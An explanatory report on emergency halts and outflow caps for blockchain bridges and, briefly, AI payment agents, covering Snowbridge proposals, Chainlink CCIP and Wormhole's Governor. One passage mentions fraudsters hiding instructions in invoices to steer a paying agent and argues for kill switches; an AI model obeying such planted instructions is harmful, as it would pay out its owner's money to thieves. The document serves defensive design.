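# Emergency halts in blockchain bridges and AI agents, and what happens when the halt itself is attacked

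## Bridges, AI agents and the two ways a halt can fail

An emergency halt stops an automated system before it can do more damage. Blockchain bridges, which hold large pooled funds while moving tokens between blockchains, often have one. AI agents, AI models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, are beginning to get them as companies let agents spend money. In both cases, somebody has the power to stop the system, and an attacker may want it too.

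Programmers of token contracts borrowed the idea and name of the circuit breaker from electrical engineering and stock markets. An electrical circuit breaker cuts the current when it passes a rated level, and after the crash of October 1987 American stock exchanges adopted rules that suspend trading when prices fall by a set percentage. Consensys Diligence's *Circuit Breakers*, a guide for those programmers, gives the example of a contract that suspends most of its functions once someone finds a bug and leaves only withdrawals open.

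### Keys, contracts and the locked pool

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain and can hold its own balance. The Ethereum project's *Introduction to smart contracts* compares it to a vending machine, which dispenses a snack in return for the right money and selection, without a shopkeeper. Transactions with a contract are irreversible.

People control their accounts with a private key, a long secret number that signs transactions. The funds stay on the public ledger, and anyone with a copy of the key can move them. Contracts have no private key, as *Ethereum accounts* explains. Their code decides who may do what, and it can give certain accounts special powers, such as the power to pause the contract. Projects often give such a power to a multisig, an account that acts only when m of its n keyholders sign, so that the power doesn't depend on a single key. A 4-of-7 multisig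 still works if its owners lose three keys, and a thief needs four keys to control it.

Suppose Alice wants to use 10 ether on a second blockchain. She sends the ether to the bridge's contract on the first chain, which locks it and publishes a record of the deposit. The second chain cannot read the first, so programs outside both chains, called relayers, wait until the deposit is final and carry a proof or a signed message across. A contract on the second chain checks it, typically by counting signatures from a set of validators, and then creates 10 "wrapped" ether for Alice. To go back, she destroys the wrapped tokens, the relayers report that, and the first contract releases 10 ether from its pool. Samiha, Rahman and Mukta (2026), in *Attack Patterns in Cross-chain Bridges*, call these stages deposit, relay, verification and execution. They add a control plane over all four, which administrators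 can use to change settings, upgrade the contracts, replace validator keys or pause the bridge.

The ether that Alice left behind is pooled with everyone else's. *SoK* (2025), a review of the bridge hacks of 2023, points out that a common design locks a large amount of tokens in only one or two contracts. This makes a single successful attack very lucrative. The damage also spreads to other chains, because wrapped tokens are worth only as much as the locked collateral they can be redeemed for. *Blockchain Attacks and Defenses* (2026) likens a shortfall in that collateral to a bank run.

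Ahmadvand, Dobaczewski and Bouzerand (2026), in *Lessons Not Learned*, count 72 bridge hacks between June 2021 and July 2026, with $3.52 billion in reported losses. Samiha and her co-authors use a later starting date and different inclusion rules, and count 48 incidents and $2.676 billion in losses, 92.4% of it from the ten largest incidents. Attackers have taken funds from bridges in different ways. At the Wormhole bridge, a bug in the signature check let the attacker create tokens without valid signatures, although every signing key stayed safe. The Ronin bridge's contract worked as written, but the attacker had stolen five of the nine signing keys, enough to approve a release. In the $292 million Kelp DAO theft of April 2026, the attacker fed false data to the one verifier whose approval the bridge required, and needed neither a contract bug nor a stolen signing key. The main argument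 for having a halt is that no list of known weaknesses will cover the next case.

### An agent that pays invoices

An AI agent can have access to its owner's money, though it doesn't hold a pool of strangers' money as a bridge does. A small firm's agent might read incoming invoices, match each one to a delivery and pay the supplier. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note for the International Monetary Fund (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), describes much the same arrangement in warehouses. The agent needs tool permissions, which are rights to use particular software, so that it can read the mailbox, search the delivery records and submit payments. To submit payments, it also needs a payment credential, which serves roughly the same purpose as a private key on a blockchain.

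The model decides which tool to call next, and ordinary software carries out the call. Davidovic and Tourpe stress the mismatch between payment systems and language models. A payment system follows fixed rules and makes payments legally final, while a language model samples its output from a probability distribution and can respond differently to the same invoice on different days. The model can also misread the invoice or follow an instruction that a fraudster has hidden in the text (a prompt injection). Once the payment is final, the firm may not get the money back. Davidovic and Tourpe therefore argue strongly for kill switches, meaning any way of stopping an agent from outside, whether by ending its process, withdrawing its credentials or blocking the resources it uses.

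### Limits, pauses and the power to resume

Bridges and AI agents can both have two kinds of brakes. An automatic limit is a software rule that blocks or slows payments once they pass a set amount, without anyone having to notice a problem. A privileged pause depends on someone with a special credential, the pause key, deciding to stop the system.

The two do different jobs, and Ahmadvand and his co-authors give a formula that shows how they fit together. Let V be the value at risk, C₀ the amount that can leave at once, r the rate at which that allowance refills, and Δ the time it takes to detect an attack and stop the bridge. Then

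loss ≤ min{V, C₀ + rΔ}

With an allowance of $1 million that refills at $1 million a day, an attacker can take at most about $1.04 million if the stop takes an hour, or $2 million if it takes a full day. Without a limit, the attacker can take all of V before anyone responds. A limit without a stop only slows the theft. The bound also goes back to V if the attacker can lift the limit.

In practice the two brakes overlap. Sigma Prime's *defensive protocol design* describes a bot outside the blockchain that looks for irregular activity and holds a pause key, so it can pause the protocol by itself. Its criteria can stay secret, unlike a rule in a public contract, but the bot can malfunction.

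The holder of a pause key is often called a guardian, which can be confusing because the word has two meanings. In discussions of emergency halts, it normally means someone who can stop activity, like the group of keyholders that the lending protocol Liqwid calls its "Pause Guardian". Wormhole uses it for the validators that approve transfers by attesting its messages, and more than two thirds of them must sign before a transfer goes through.

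The power to halt a system is also separate from the power to restart it. On a bridge, the resume authority, meaning whoever can lift the halt, may be the guardian or another body, or the halt may expire on a timer. The scoring scheme in *Lessons Not Learned* marks down a pause that has neither a timer nor a way for users to exit, because "an indefinite freeze" is "itself a denial of withdrawal".

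### Safety and liveness

In computer science terms, a halt protects safety but interrupts liveness. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, distinguished safety properties, which state that something will not happen, from liveness properties, which state that something must happen. A bridge's central safety property is that no tokens leave the pool without a genuine matching event on the other chain. The corresponding liveness property is that every valid withdrawal eventually goes through. For the invoice agent, the safety property would be that it never pays a false invoice, and the liveness property would be that it eventually pays every real one.

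Alpern and Schneider (1985) formalised the distinction in *Defining Liveness*, which treats a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states. A property is a safety property if every run that violates it reaches a point after which no continuation can satisfy it. It is a liveness property if every finite beginning of a run can be continued in a way that satisfies it. A theft violates a safety property, since a refund does not undo the unauthorised release. The requirement that withdrawals eventually complete is a liveness property, because a delayed withdrawal can still arrive.

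A system that does nothing satisfies every safety property, as the newsletter Computer Things notes in *Safety and Liveness Properties* (2020), but it also never does anything good. A halt pushes a system towards that state. It blocks honest withdrawals along with thefts because nobody can reliably tell them apart when the halt is used. If the software could, it would reject only the thefts, and no halt would be needed. OpenZeppelin, which publishes a widely used pause function for contracts, acknowledges that pausing denies service to all other users. The number of users affected depends on the halt's scope. In *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, Elem and Talmon (2026) distinguish five levels of scope, from a single account to an entire network.

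Under the strict definition, a three-day pause does not violate liveness, because liveness requires only that an action happen eventually and sets no deadline. A halt violates it only if nobody ever lifts the halt. A promise to pay within 24 hours is a safety property, since there is a definite moment at which the bridge has broken it. Writers on blockchains use the term more loosely and count any loss of service as a liveness failure. The strict definition is still useful because it shows why the resume authority matters so much, as it decides whether a halt is a delay or a loss.

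A halt can also interrupt an action partway through. If a bridge stops after Alice's deposit but before the second chain creates her tokens, she has neither the deposit nor the tokens until the bridge resumes. If the firm's agent stops after it pays an invoice but before it records the payment, it may pay the invoice again when it restarts.

### False halts and failed halts

A halt can fail in two ways. A false halt is one that should not have happened, whether it was triggered by mistake or through abuse. A failed halt is one that was needed but came too late, only in part, or not at all. Elem and Talmon report a failed halt at Balancer, a decentralised exchange that lost funds in an exploit in November 2025. Its designers had allowed emergency pauses in certain pools only for a fixed period. The exploit succeeded in pools where that period had expired, because nobody could pause them. In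 newer pools, where the period was still running, the team paused and contained the loss. Fear of false halts has also shaped designs. MakerDAO, the project behind the stablecoin DAI, built an emergency shutdown and later dropped it. Elem and Talmon attribute the difficulty of keeping such a mechanism partly to the risk that someone would trigger it maliciously.

Making a halt easier to trigger reduces failed halts but increases false ones. In an example with invented numbers, the power to pause is split among five people, each with one key. Each person has a 20% chance of being out of reach when an attack begins, and thieves have a 2% chance of obtaining any given key. If all these events are independent, the odds for each number of required signatures are as follows.

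| Signatures needed | Chance that the team cannot pause when it must | Chance that thieves can pause at will |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.03% | 9.6% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 0.008% |
| 5 of 5 | 67% | under 0.001% |

Each step down the table makes abuse harder and rescue less likely. The extremes look bad and the middle looks rather good, which agrees with the scoring scheme of Ahmadvand and his co-authors. In that scheme, a pause can get the top score if it needs at least two signatures but not all of them, and gets a middling score if it needs a single key or a unanimous group. The table's weak point is its assumption that keys are compromised independently. Ronin's attacker obtained five of nine keys, which would be almost impossible if the thefts were independent. Keys that share an office, a cloud account or a software supplier can be compromised together, and the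 right-hand column is then far too optimistic.

Automatic limits involve the same choice. A cap of $10,000 a day on the firm's agent will block a genuine $30,000 bill for a new machine, but raising the cap to $40,000 will also let a forged $30,000 bill through.

Halts should often be easy to trigger if the only concern is a single honest mistake, because an afternoon without withdrawals costs less than an empty pool. This is less clear if an attacker can repeat the false halt or wants the freeze for its own sake. Elem and Talmon's cost model shows how easy this case is to overlook, since it has no separate term for a hostile halt. The model adds up the damage done before containment, the disruption the halt causes, and a standing cost for having a privileged power at all, which they estimate from market value and public sentiment.

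### When the brake is the target

In *A Pattern Language for Blockchain Governance*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2022) recommended an emergency-stop function in every contract, but warned that if the privileged parties are compromised, attackers can use it to deny service to everyone. Davidovic and Tourpe similarly warn that poorly designed kill switches for payment agents can become single points of failure and widen the attack surface.

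The central question is whether a privileged halt can be safe when its own key, trigger or detector is compromised. A thief with the pause key can cause a false halt, while one with the power to resume or to raise the limit can make a halt fail by lifting the restriction and then draining the pool. An attacker can also set off or block the trigger, which is the rule or procedure that turns an alarm into a stop. False data can cause a detector to stop a healthy system or miss a theft, without anyone stealing a key. A safe halt would have to keep the damage from both false and failed halts small, even when the wrong person controls it.

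## Automatic limits on outflows: how a bridge circuit breaker counts and trips

Snowbridge's *RFC-0167* (2026) proposes an automatic limit for the bridge, which links the Polkadot network to Ethereum, and explains the design choices its developers made and the options they rejected. The design dates from 28 May 2026 and was still a proposal that August. In the Polkadot Technical Fellowship's *OpenDev Call · Proceedings · 18 August 2026* (2026), Clara van Staden of the Snowbridge team described it as considerably more complicated than a companion proposal for an emergency pause, and put it off to a later call. Her team had not started building either one. The bridge held about $20 million at the time, and the proposed caps had never been applied to real traffic.

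### What the meter counts

Snowbridge holds ether and other Ethereum tokens in an Ethereum contract called the Gateway, which also mints wrapped versions of Polkadot's tokens. A thief can therefore profit by making the Gateway release locked tokens or mint unbacked ones. The team proposes a separate cap on each operation for each token.

The meter sits in the Gateway because value leaves the bridge there. The team lists six kinds of failure, including a forged commitment from Polkadot, a stolen relayer key and a decoding bug in the Gateway itself, and all of them end with the Gateway releasing or minting assets. Some don't involve Polkadot at all, so a meter on the Polkadot side would miss them. The proposal still puts a second, looser cap on that side as a backup.

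A circuit breaker can miss a theft if it measures outflows in the wrong place. Chainflip's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how an attacker used stolen key shares on 21 November 2026 to produce valid vault signatures outside the cross-chain exchange's network, and took about $12.6 million. Chainflip does not draw this lesson itself, but a limit that counted the protocol's own withdrawal requests would have missed the theft because the protocol never requested those withdrawals.

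Snowbridge's meter would count net flow, meaning outflow minus inflow. If users withdraw 900 ether in a day and deposit 700, the meter reads 200. Counting net flow keeps traders who send the same money back and forth from using up everyone's allowance. The team took the idea from Hydration, an exchange on Polkadot.

### The window and the unit

The Gateway would keep 24 hourly totals for each capped token and add them up, dropping the oldest as each new hour begins. This sliding sum prevents someone from taking one day's allowance just before midnight and the next day's just after, which a limit that resets at midnight would allow. The team chose 24 hours because it expects a security council to need roughly that long to notice a problem.

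The caps are in tokens instead of dollars. A dollar cap needs a price feed, and an attacker who pushes down a token's reported price while draining it can make the outflow look smaller than it is. Token caps avoid this, but each token then needs its own cap and governance vote, and nothing adds up losses across tokens. Each capped transfer also uses 10,000 to 15,000 more gas, the unit Ethereum uses to charge for computation. Caps are therefore optional, and the team would leave tokens with little locked value uncapped.

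### A formula that does not fit its window

The breaker trips when the 24-hour total passes the cap, which the team would eventually set with this formula:

cap = max(5 × median hourly net flow over the trailing 7 days, floor)

The floor is the minimum cap that governance chooses for each token. Suppose the bridge holds 3,000 ether, and in the median hour of the past week 2 more ether left than arrived. Five times the median is 10 ether, so a floor of 300 ether raises the cap to 300, while a floor of 5 leaves it at 10.

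A cap of 10 ether would be unworkable because it applies to a 24-hour total, and 24 hours at the median rate of 2 ether an hour come to 48. With a steady flow, ordinary traffic would trip the breaker after about five hours. This would happen whatever the median was, because the cap is only five times the median hour. The formula isn't strictly contradictory, since a few hours of heavy deposits can bring a day's total down to zero while the median hour stays at 2. But it fits badly with the team's expectation that the caps will "almost never fire in normal operation".

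Perhaps the factor of five was meant for an hourly cap, since the proposal mentions a slow drain "just under the per-hour rate" but defines no hourly limit. Using the median day instead of the median hour would also give a sensible figure, 5 × 48 = 240 ether.

Under the current formula, the floor almost always sets the cap. For the median term to reach 300 ether, the median hourly net outflow would have to be 60 ether. At a steady rate, that is 1,440 ether a day, which would empty the pool in about two days. On a bridge where deposits and withdrawals roughly balance, the median is close to zero, so the cap equals the floor and governance is in effect choosing a fixed limit.

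The team's starting values, for use until it has flow data, are already of that kind. It suggests capping 24-hour outflows at about 5% of locked value for tokens that people mostly hold, such as wrapped bitcoin; 10% for ether and similar assets; and 15% for stablecoins, which move more. For 3,000 locked ether, the 10% tier gives a cap of 300, thirty times the median term. The team plans to switch to the formula once it has the data. Unless governance also sets a high floor, that switch would replace a usable cap with one that trips on ordinary days.

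### What happens to a blocked transfer

Once the breaker trips, the Gateway blocks that operation for that token for 24 hours. The other operation on the same token still works, as do both operations on other tokens.

A user bringing ether back from Polkadot has already destroyed the wrapped tokens there, and would be left with nothing if the Gateway accepted the message without releasing the ether. The team's rule for avoiding this is "defer, don't revert". Despite the name, the relayer's transaction does revert, but the Gateway checks the cap before it marks the message as used, so the message stays valid and a relayer can deliver it after the lockdown. The relayer loses the gas on a failed attempt, so the team wants relayer software to read the end time of the lockdown and wait. If gas prices rise in the meantime and the prepaid fee no longer covers delivery, anyone can add a tip.

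This works well for a transfer that arrives during a lockdown, but the transfer that triggers the lockdown is harder to handle. When a transaction reverts, Ethereum discards everything it wrote to storage, so a transfer that reverts can't also record that a lockdown has begun. The Gateway could let that transfer through and lock the token afterwards, but then a single enormous theft would go through in full. It could instead record the lockdown, end the call without reverting, and leave the message unused. This looks like the better fix, though the proposal doesn't specify it.

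A legitimate transfer larger than the cap can still get stuck under that repair. Someone withdrawing 400 ether against a cap of 300 would trip the breaker, wait a day, and trip it again on the next attempt, unless new deposits had made room or governance had raised the cap. By then, the user has already destroyed the wrapped tokens. The team lists a single transfer above the cap among the cases it wants to simulate, but doesn't specify the result it expects. Its notation also suggests that the Gateway processes at least some messages in numerical order. If so, a deferred ether withdrawal would delay the messages numbered after it, whatever token they carry.

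### How the limit lifts

Only a timer ends the lockdown. The team left out a manual reset because a governance vote typically takes at least 24 hours, so the timer would always expire first. Snowbridge's *emergency procedures* require even a halt to go through a referendum track on which the Polkadot Fellowship must whitelist the call. Because only the timer can end the lockdown, an attacker can't steal the power to lift it early, and no one can extend it.

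It also means the limit lifts whether or not the attack is over. After 24 hours the old outflows drop out of the sum, and the full 300 ether is available again. The team accepts this because the cap is only meant to give someone time to trigger a full halt. The team proposes letting anyone trigger that halt by putting down a large deposit. A false alarm delays users of one token by a day at most, except for the oversized transfers described above.

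### Buckets that refill

Chainlink's Cross-Chain Interoperability Protocol (CCIP), which many token issuers use to move their tokens between chains, limits transfers with a refilling bucket instead of a window and a lockdown. According to Chainlink's *How Rate Limits Work*, the bucket starts full, with a capacity C, and refills continuously at r tokens per second. Each transfer takes its amount out of the bucket, and CCIP rejects a transfer until the bucket holds enough to cover it. The most that can leave in a time T is therefore C + rT, the same allowance plus refill as in the loss formula of Ahmadvand and his co-authors.

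For example, a bucket might hold 150 ether and refill at 150 ether a day, or 6.25 an hour. A thief who finds it full can take 150 ether at once, about 156 within the first hour and 300 within the first day. A rolling cap of 300 ether a day allows the same first-day total, but the thief can take all of it in the first minute. The bucket halves the immediate loss but inconveniences honest users. In the long run it allows only 150 ether a day, half as much as the rolling cap, and a 200-ether transfer has to be split. Someone who wants to move 40 ether just after the bucket has emptied must wait 6.4 hours.

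Readers of these guarantees can easily forget that the bucket refills. Hyperlane's *rate limited ISM*, the documentation for a similar bucket on another bridge, gives the bucket's maximum capacity as the most an attacker can drain before it empties. That is correct for a theft that takes seconds, but if the theft goes unnoticed for a day, the refill in this example doubles the amount the attacker can drain.

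CCIP keeps a separate bucket for each combination of token, connected chain and direction. Operators often set the outbound limit slightly below the inbound limit at the other end, so that a transfer that leaves one chain doesn't get stuck on arrival at the next. Chainlink's *Rate Limit Management Overview* warns that a wrong setting can halt bridging or let through more than the operator intended, and changes take effect immediately. An operator can easily set the limit far too low by entering it in whole tokens, because the contract counts in the token's smallest unit.

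Operators can also lower the limit manually to stop nearly all traffic for one token on one route. An enabled limit can't be zero, so Chainlink's *Emergency Actions (Incident Response Only)* instructs them to set both the capacity and the refill rate to 1. The account that can do this, usually a multisig, can raise the limit just as quickly. The Snowbridge team maintains that its own cap could fail only through calibration errors, which leaves out the risk from whoever has the power to change the cap.

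### Wormhole's Governor

Wormhole's rate limiter, the Governor, sets a 24-hour dollar limit on the total outflow from each chain. A transfer that would exceed this limit waits in a queue until older transfers drop out of the 24-hour window (Wormhole, 2024). According to *0007 governor*, the Governor's design paper, any transfer above a set size always waits 24 hours and does not count towards the limit. Smaller transfers go through at once if there is room, and otherwise wait until there is or until 24 hours have passed.

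After 24 hours, a queued transfer goes out even if the limit is still full. The Governor therefore delays a large theft without capping it, and someone has to find the theft in the queue and act within the day to stop it. This inconveniences honest users much less than Snowbridge's rule, because even a transfer larger than the entire limit arrives the next day.

Wormhole's validators run the Governor in their own software, so it can hold back only transfers that need their signatures. In the earlier Wormhole theft, the attacker minted tokens by getting around the signature check, so the Governor would not have detected the minting. It could, however, have delayed a later attempt to move those tokens to another chain through the validators.

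Counting in dollars also means relying on prices. Wormhole's *docs* describe two prices for each token, one built into the software and one fetched from the data site CoinGecko every five to ten minutes. The Snowbridge team's description of the Governor as using fixed values instead of a live feed is therefore only half right. If CoinGecko's price is wrongly low, the Governor uses the built-in price. That guards against undercounting, although the protection weakens if the market has risen a long way since the last software release. A wrongly high price would still use up the limit too early. The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed the code in *Wormhole Governors and Watchers* (2023) and listed the dependence on a single outside price source as an informational finding.

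By 2024, several chains were often at nearly 100% of their Governor limits, mainly because traders were sending money out and back again. In a design discussion, Wormhole contributors worried about repeated requests for larger limits and pressure to raise them beyond what validators considered safe. Wormhole therefore added "flow cancelling", which subtracts incoming transfers of certain stablecoins from the usage of the chain they arrive on, so that a round trip uses no net capacity. In tests on past transfers, net flows were much lower than outflows alone. Wormhole restricted the change to stablecoins because they accounted for much of the congestion, and because crediting more volatile tokens would have made the count depend on their price swings.

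| | Snowbridge (proposed) | Chainlink CCIP | Wormhole Governor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Tokens | Tokens | US dollars |
| Scope of one limit | One token, one operation | One token, one route, one direction | All governed outflow from one chain |
| How it counts | Net flow over 24 hourly totals | Bucket with continuous refill | Rolling 24 hours, some stablecoin inflows credited |
| Transfer over the limit | Deferred, token locked for 24 hours | Rejected until the bucket refills | Queued |
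| If nobody intervenes | Full cap available again after 24 hours | Outflow continues at the refill rate | Queued transfer goes out within 24 hours |

The track record of bridges with caps is weak evidence that caps work. The Snowbridge team notes that bridges which adopted them, including Wormhole and CCIP, have not suffered a catastrophic drain since, while Nomad, Ronin and others without caps did. But the comparison covers only a handful of bridges, teams that install caps are probably more careful in other ways, and the absence of a drain doesn't show that a cap prevented one. A calculation from Nomad's loss of $190 million over 150 minutes is more convincing. If that was roughly the whole pool, a working 10% cap on every token would have limited the first day's loss to about $19 million.

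### The standard that stalled

In July 2023 a group of developers proposed ERC-7265, a standard circuit breaker that any Ethereum protocol could add. A protocol would send its outgoing tokens through the breaker's contract, set a threshold for each token, and choose whether transfers over the threshold should fail or be held in the breaker for a cooling-off period. Blockworks' *DeFi ‘circuit breaker’ could drastically reduce hacks and thefts* (2023) traces the project to a hackathon in Tokyo and to the rate limits of an earlier lending application, Umee. Two of the developers, Meir Bank and Philippe Dumonet, had looked at how people normally use such protocols and found that a protocol's funds rarely fell suddenly by more than 25% except during a hack. Bank told The Block, in *Ethereum community members propose new standard to mitigate DeFi hacks* (2023), that the standard had "very few downsides"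 for protocols whose governance can upgrade them.

A co-founder of the security firm Consensys Diligence disagreed in *(Breaking) Circuits on Ethereum*. For more than seven years, his teams had reported anything that could stop a protocol from running as a vulnerability, and this proposal would add one deliberately. He dropped some objections after reading the code, partly because a flaw in an isolated breaker would probably disable only the breaker. His main remaining objection was that one large user's legitimate withdrawal could trigger a halt for everyone. A separate buffer for recent deposits is meant to reduce this risk by letting money that has just come in leave again without counting toward the limit. But the faster the buffer fades, the easier it becomes to trip the breaker deliberately.

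The reviewer knew of no live implementation. Developers on Starknet, another network, restated the design almost unchanged in *[SNIP] Circuit Breakers*. In *DeFi Circuit Breakers in 2026*, the pseudonymous blogger ohmygod (2026) called ERC-7265 "The Standard Nobody Implemented" and blamed the difficulty of setting thresholds, the knock-on effects on connected protocols, and trading bots that could profit from delayed withdrawals. One pseudonymous post can't establish that nobody ever used the standard, but it seems that it never caught on and that individual bridges kept building their own limits.

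### Tight caps and loose caps

Thresholds are hard to set in every design here. Krešimir Klas, who built such a system for Kai, a financial protocol on the Sui network, explains in *Circuit Breakers Can Break What They Protect* (2026) how a tight cap can harm a lending market. Borrowers put up collateral, and when its price falls, other users called liquidators repay the loan and take the collateral before it is worth less than the debt. A sharp fall in prices brings a burst of these transactions. If the limiter blocks them, the loans go bad, and the protocol takes the kind of loss that the limiter was supposed to prevent. Klas would exempt liquidations where the contract's own checks already cover them, or set the limits high enough to handle a crash.

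The *Signaling Proposal* on transfer limits for the Cosmos Hub, a network whose token is called ATOM, is an example of a loose cap. It suggested limiting net flow on several of the Hub's smaller routes to 1% of the ATOM supply a day, or 3.9 million ATOM per route. Average outflow from the whole Hub was about 400,000 ATOM a day, more than 90% of it to a single destination, so each small route could carry nearly ten times the Hub's total daily outflow before the breaker tripped. The proposal described these limits as conservative enough to avoid false positives, which is surely right, but they would also have allowed a theft of 3.9 million ATOM through any one of the routes.

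Small protocols have less choice in where to set the cap. If a bridge holds $20 million in total, a 10% cap is $2 million at most, and one institution moving its holdings can exceed that on an ordinary day. Klas thinks some false alarms are unavoidable at this size.

Writers also disagree about whether a cap should follow the size of the pool. The blogger ohmygod calls fixed thresholds a common mistake, because a figure that suits a $100 million pool makes no sense once the pool has shrunk to $10 million. Klas prefers fixed figures with periodic review. If the cap grows with the pool, an attacker who can inflate the pool during the attack also loosens the cap. Klas's approach is better for a bridge, since a governance vote every few months can keep up with growth and a cap that responds within minutes gains little. Snowbridge's seven-day median is a reasonable compromise, because an attacker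 would have to distort at least half of the 168 hourly figures to move the median arbitrarily far.

### Net and gross together

Counting net flow reduces false alarms, but it lets an attacker steal more than the cap when deposits offset the forged withdrawals. Suppose the net cap is 300 ether and users deposit 2,000 ether on a busy day. Forged withdrawals of 2,300 ether would stay within the cap. The pool would shrink by only 300 ether, but the shortfall would be 2,300 because the new depositors would hold wrapped tokens for 2,000 ether that is no longer there. Klas and the Snowbridge team both point out that an attacker need not wait for a busy day, because the attacker's own deposits also offset withdrawals. The Snowbridge team is considering a delay of a few minutes before a deposit counts, which would help against an attacker who deposits and quickly withdraws, but not on a day of heavy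 honest deposits.

Klas's answer is a second cap on gross outflow, which deposits don't offset. A gross cap of 900 ether stops the theft at 900, however much is deposited. But ordinary round trips also use up the gross cap, and that kind of congestion led Wormhole to stop counting outflows alone. The gross cap therefore has to be well above the net cap, so it limits the damage less tightly.

### Holding the excess in escrow

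Another response is to make false alarms less harmful to users. In Klas's design, a user can always close a position in full. This repays the debt and ends the market risk, but the protocol pays out only as much cash as the cap allows. The rest goes into escrow, and the user holds a claim that pays out as the window clears. If the withdrawal turns out to be part of a theft, the team can freeze what is still in escrow and take it back. The team can set tighter caps because a false alarm delays an honest user's payment instead of blocking the exit.

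Escrow suits a lending market better than a bridge. A borrower who has closed a position is no longer exposed to price changes, but someone waiting for 10 ether from a bridge is still exposed to the ether price and can't sell. Escrow also gives someone the power to cancel claims, and other contracts can no longer assume that a withdrawal finishes in one step.

The Snowbridge team considered queuing pending payments in the Gateway but rejected the idea. A queue would have added complicated code to the contract that holds the money, and an attacker with valid-looking messages could have filled the queue. The team would also have had to decide in what order to pay once the limit lifted, and whether to pay everyone at once. Deferral avoids these problems because unpaid messages stay on the Polkadot side. Users wait for their money either way, so the simpler method is probably right for a first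 version.

### Thefts that stay under the cap

A thief who takes slightly less than the cap never trips the breaker. At just under 300 ether a day, the thief could empty a pool of 3,000 in a little over nine days. Snowbridge would send a warning when a token's net flow passed 80% of its cap, but the recommended alert is a log entry and a chat message, while a trip pages the engineer on call.

The same thief could take slightly less than the limit from every token at once. Per-token caps would still hold the loss to a known share of each capped pool, but none would trip, and uncapped tokens would have no limit. Chainlink's *CCIP v1.6.0 RateLimiter Library API Reference* shows that CCIP's code allows for a limit on combined value alongside the per-token limits. The Snowbridge team considers this combination fully defended but has left it for later because it needs a price feed. With both kinds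 of limit in place, a manipulated price would do less harm, because the token caps would still apply.

A rate limit cannot distinguish a slow theft from legitimate transfers at the same pace. To detect the theft, a bridge has to check that the wrapped tokens in circulation match the tokens in the pool. Wormhole runs such a check, the Global Accountant, alongside the Governor.

### A faster second layer

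Klas builds such comparisons into software that runs outside the blockchain. The software copies the protocol's entire state and checks it every time Sui publishes an update, about four times a second. The amounts issued must exactly match the amounts backing them, so a mismatch proves that something has broken, whereas an unusual outflow only suggests it. When the software finds a mismatch, it sends a command to pause the affected part of the protocol, using a key that can only issue pauses.

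The Snowbridge team and Klas both rely on a second layer to make calibration easier, but they draw opposite conclusions about the caps. For the Snowbridge team, a separate emergency halt means the caps can be much higher, because they only have to catch drains too fast for a person to stop. Klas concludes that caps can be tight and windows short, because the limiter only has to hold for seconds or minutes. They differ because their second layers work at different speeds. Snowbridge's depends on a person noticing the drain, so the limiter's window has to last a day. The team considered adding windows of an hour or 15 minutes but decided against it for now, because each would need its own calibration and produce more false alarms.

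Suppose Snowbridge had a fast monitor and capped outflows at 50 ether in any 15 minutes. Honest users could then move up to 4,800 ether a day, sixteen times the daily cap of 300. If the monitor paused the bridge within a few minutes, a thief would get 50 ether instead of 300. If the pause failed, the thief could take 50 ether every 15 minutes and empty the pool in about 15 hours, compared with nine days under the daily cap.

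## Pause keys: who can stop a bridge, how fast, and with what results

An outflow cap slows a theft until someone stops the bridge, and stopping it usually requires a pause key. The bridge's contract stores a value, either "paused" or "running", and each function that the developers want to be able to stop checks this value first. Only the address that holds the pause role can change it. While the contract is paused, calls to those functions fail and the money stays where it is.

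The OP Stack is the software behind Optimism and a family of other chains built on top of Ethereum. Each chain has a portal contract on Ethereum that carries out withdrawals. According to Optimism's *Pausing the bridge*, an address called the guardian can pause and resume these withdrawals. A pause stops every withdrawal from the chain and can't target a single user or transaction, while deposits continue. It doesn't stop withdrawals through exchanges or independent bridges that serve the same chain, so Optimism advises their operators to watch the contract and stop their own withdrawals when it pauses.

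This halt is quick because the switch is on the same chain as the money, and the portal checks the switch when it pays out. One transaction on Ethereum therefore stops both new withdrawals and those users have already begun on the other chain. Snowbridge lacks both the same-chain switch and the check at payment.

### From the alarm to the halt

Snowbridge currently has no pause key and can be halted only by referendum. Under its runbook, the on-call team responds to a visible loss of funds or to a bug report that a member has confirmed with a working example. One member may order a halt alone if money is visibly leaving. Otherwise two must agree, because the referendum is public and calling one reveals that the bridge may be vulnerable. Anyone on the team can submit the referendum, but only a Fellow of rank 3 or higher can submit the whitelisting request, which the runbook calls the bottleneck.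 The whole process takes "hours, not minutes", according to the runbook.

Snowbridge's *RFC-0166* (2026), the companion to the cap proposal, would replace all this with a single call that anyone could make by putting down a deposit. The call would send seven orders. The Polkadot side of the bridge runs on two chains. BridgeHub handles messages to and from Ethereum, and users start their transfers on AssetHub. Four of the orders come in pairs because the bridge runs an old and a new version side by side.

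| Order | Where and when it takes effect | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | BridgeHub, normally at once | Messages arriving from Ethereum (old and new version) |
| 3 and 4 | BridgeHub, normally at once | New messages to Ethereum (old and new version) |
| 5 | BridgeHub, normally at once | Updates about the state of Ethereum |
| 6 | AssetHub, after 1–2 minutes | Users starting transfers to Ethereum |
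| 7 | Ethereum, after 1–2 minutes | Users starting transfers to Polkadot |

The first five orders only change stored values on the chain that receives the call. The sixth travels as a message between chains. The seventh requires a relayer to carry a proof to Ethereum, which took about 20 minutes before a faster proof method became available. In the meantime, users on AssetHub can still send transfers, which the third and fourth orders are meant to reject at BridgeHub.

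The order to halt the Ethereum side has to cross the bridge that is being halted. In the proposal, the order can still get through because the old outbound queue passes governance commands even when it is halted. For today's manual halts, the team should schedule the Ethereum order before halting the outbound queues, according to the runbook.

Any of the seven orders can fail without cancelling the others, and the software retries the failed ones in later blocks. The team chose this design because an attack may congest the network, and one undeliverable message could otherwise cancel the whole halt and leave the bridge open during the attack. But a halt can be left half finished, so operators have to check which parts have closed, and some users will have locked money on Ethereum without receiving anything on Polkadot. The team prefers that to letting more forged transfers through.

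### Payments that a halt does not stop

If a withdrawal is already in BridgeHub's message queue when the halt arrives, BridgeHub still processes it, a relayer delivers it, and the Gateway on Ethereum releases the tokens. The Gateway doesn't check its operating mode before releasing tokens, so the seventh order only makes it refuse transfers that start on Ethereum. The team gives this as the main reason for also having caps.

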